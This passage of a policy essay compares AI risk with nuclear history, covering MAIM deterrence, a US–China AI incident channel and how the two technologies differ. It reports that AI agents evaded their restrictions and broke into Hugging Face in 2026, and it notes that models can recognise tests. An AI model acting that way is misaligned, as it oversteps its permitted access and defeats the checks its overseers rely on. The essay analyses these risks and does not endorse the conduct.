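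The threshold for sabotage is also unclear. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but AI developers improve their systems in many small steps, and no single step may look like a bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall a saying associated with the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word, and point out that MAIM works only if leaders already believe that their rivals consider advanced AI dangerous enough to justify an attack.

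They worry most about hidden projects. One country might wrongly conclude that a data centre was training its rival's most advanced system, perhaps because the rival had started to hide its work, and fire missiles at it. Such an attack would be more likely if AI improved computer defences enough to stop cyberattacks, few of which have done severe damage even in recent wars. Over time, better algorithms and chips would also let developers train powerful systems without huge data centres, leaving fewer targets to watch. MAIM might then delay superintelligence, but probably couldn't prevent it permanently.

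A delay in AI development would give researchers more time to prevent misalignment. But countries in a standoff would also want AI systems that could defeat an adversary, and training systems for that might encourage them to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say which effect would be larger. They don't rule out deterrence, because a race could also end in nuclear war and they don't know whether deterrence or a race is more likely to cause one.

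Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks, just as Cold War analysts who studied mutual assured destruction were not advocating nuclear war. They contrast MAIM with more aggressive proposals, such as seizing a monopoly on superintelligence or destroying everyone's AI chips. They also think governments can keep sabotage from escalating if they maintain the arrangement carefully.

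This is a fair answer to the charge of warmongering, but it doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. To avoid them, governments would need to agree on which projects are forbidden and let each other check for them. Rivals who could do that could probably sign a treaty, and sabotage could be one way to enforce it. MAIM is more convincing as a prediction of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping them safe.

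### Hotlines and incident channels

A more modest remedy is to tell a rival about an accident before the rival draws the wrong conclusion. During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up the first hotline, a direct teleprinter link. In 1971 they signed an agreement on what each would report to the other in an emergency.

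The United States and China have started on something similar for AI. They held a first round of talks shortly before their leaders met in Washington, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The table compares the 1971 agreement with what the two governments had reportedly disclosed about the channel by late November.

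| | US–Soviet agreement, 1971 | US–China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Unexplained incidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, unidentified objects on warning systems, and interference with those systems | AI "incidents", with no public definition |
| Duty to limit the damage | Make the weapon harmless or destroy it | None announced |
| Advance notice | Missile launches that will go beyond national territory towards the other country | None announced |
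| Who sends the message | The government, by hotline if it is urgent | Not announced |
| Who controls the technology | The government | Mostly private companies |

Since September, the US and China have mainly made further promises. In early November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

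Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This is broader than the understanding between Biden and Xi in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it appears in no written statement from the summit, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "AI".)

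Two months is too short to call the channel a failure, since the United States and the Soviet Union took eight years to get from the hotline to the accidents agreement. It is harder to judge whether the same remedy would work for AI.

Supporters of the comparison argue that a quick message can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and that AI accidents could cause such misunderstandings. The second claim is plausible. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

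A government can send a quick message only if it knows what has happened. The Soviet and American governments owned their nuclear weapons and employed the people who guarded them. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so on the day of the attack the US government would have had nothing to report through a hotline. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on when an incident was serious enough to pass on. California usually gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is far too slow for a hotline.

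The specialists VOA interviewed also disagreed about which incidents should prompt a message. Triolo thought an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's rule would produce many more messages and could reveal trouble earlier, but officials might stop paying attention to them. Chan's rule would reserve the channel for emergencies but leave out most near misses.

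The recipient also has to believe the message. A government that deliberately launched a cyberattack would also say it was an accident. In 1995 Russian officers could follow the Norwegian rocket on radar and see that it was heading away from Russia. An AI developer could share its agents' records as evidence, but these might expose valuable secrets. Hatz notes a related lesson from Ding's work on nuclear safety, that sharing complex technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks giving away sensitive information.

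Finally, a channel only works if somebody answers and passes the message on. Washington and Beijing agreed in November 2023 to reopen contacts between their armed forces, but progress was slow. In 1995 Norway's notice of a rocket launch reached Russia but not the radar crews. Regular tests of a channel for AI incidents, using invented cases, would probably reveal such failures. They would also give staff on both sides practice before they had to judge a real message.

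### How the differences change the risk

A nuclear weapon can go off by accident, but it has no aims of its own and will not look for a way around its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. That difference makes AI harder to contain. Unlike a bomb, though, an AI agent can refuse to take part in an attack, and some of those agents refused to join the one on Hugging Face. Refusals reduce the risk a little, but hundreds of other agents took part, so developers can't yet rely on refusals as a safeguard.

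AI also has large everyday benefits, which make it harder to stop using a system after a warning sign. The US Air Force could end its routine flights of nuclear-armed bombers in 1968 without disrupting daily life, but switching off a widely used AI system could disrupt hospitals and businesses. Constant use reveals many faults early, and companies want to fix the ones that annoy their customers. But the most dangerous faults may be rare ones that customers never see, so on balance the benefits probably make a catastrophe harder to prevent.

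Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Competition gives companies a reason to hurry. In a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, which Hatz describes, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the total risk if it encourages them to release less mature systems sooner. However, a government can sue, fine or inspect a company much more easily than outsiders could control Strategic Air Command. Nuclear power also provides examples of regulation, such as making plant operators liable for damage and requiring them to carry insurance. Private control therefore raises the risk if governments leave companies alone, but could lower it if governments regulate them well.

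No event has demonstrated the danger of AI as Hiroshima demonstrated the danger of the atomic bomb. This makes it harder for governments to agree on costly precautions if the danger is real, but it is also a reason to be less sure that it is. Even Hiroshima was not enough to bring about international control, since the Baruch Plan failed within a few years. Smaller events may still have some effect. Trump, who had long opposed AI regulation, began to talk about guardrails with China after months of incidents and a series of technical outages, though he still rejects international regulation.

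Finally, AI models, unlike nuclear weapons, are easy to copy. A thief who stole a model's weights could run as many copies as the available computers allowed. In his 2022 study of the Manhattan Project, Ord found that Soviet spies obtained its secrets despite the security at Los Alamos. He expects AI secrets to leak at a similar rate, which would leave the leading developer little time to work on safety before its rivals caught up.

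Several researchers want to control advanced chips because they are physical objects made by a few suppliers. Baker (2023), who studied nuclear verification, thinks such controls could make AI agreements about as manageable as nuclear ones. Sastry and colleagues (2024) are more cautious because chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect than uranium. Chip controls are also less effective once somebody has released a trained model.

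Because software is easy to copy, it is also easier to test, which reduces the risk from ordinary faults. Testing helps less against a model that can recognise a test, and it doesn't stop people who want to cause harm from using their copies to do so.

### The case for dropping the comparison

A critic could object that people usually justify comparing AI with nuclear weapons by how much harm each could do, even though how much harm AI could do is in dispute. Two equally large dangers can also need completely different precautions. Most of the detailed lessons from the nuclear record concern missiles that arrive in half an hour, governments that own all the weapons, and machines that stay locked until someone gives an order, none of which applies to AI.

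People can also find support in nuclear history for almost any conclusion. The long peace after 1945 can be read as evidence that humanity was lucky or that leaders were careful. People can cite Petrov's case to argue for keeping humans in the decision or for not depending on them. Researchers cannot rerun history to find out which interpretation is right.

The comparison may even do harm, because officials who think of AI as the next atomic bomb may conclude that they need to build it first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned that talk of a race to AGI might cause one. They did not think a true race was under way in 2025, partly because researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many developers published their models' weights. Most of the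 scholars in Hatz's review also deny that AI competition as a whole is an arms race.

Critics can add that other fields offer closer comparisons. Airlines investigate accidents and near misses in a technology that people use every day. Drug companies have to test their products before selling them. Software companies deal with systems that anyone can copy and that attackers constantly probe.

Hatz argues that nuclear technology and AI don't have to be alike for the comparison to be useful, because it also helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But if similarities and differences both count in the comparison's favour, it is hard to see what could count against it. Many of the negative lessons are also useful only because somebody first proposed copying a nuclear institution. For example, it was worth explaining why an atomic energy agency for AI might not work because so many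 people had suggested one.

Much of what this history seems to teach does not depend on AI being like a nuclear weapon. The experiments on automation bias used flight simulators, those on near misses were about spacecraft and hurricanes, and Perrow's theory began with a power plant.

Comparisons with other fields are less useful for understanding relations between armed rivals. Airlines and drug companies work under regulators who can ground an aircraft or withdraw a medicine, but no authority has such power over the United States and China. If an AI system from one country damaged the other, the damaged country's officials would have to decide whether it was an accident, relying on incomplete information from a government they distrusted. The long record of nuclear false alarms is the best available evidence of how officials handle that kind of problem, but it is much weaker evidence of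 whether anyone could control the AI system.
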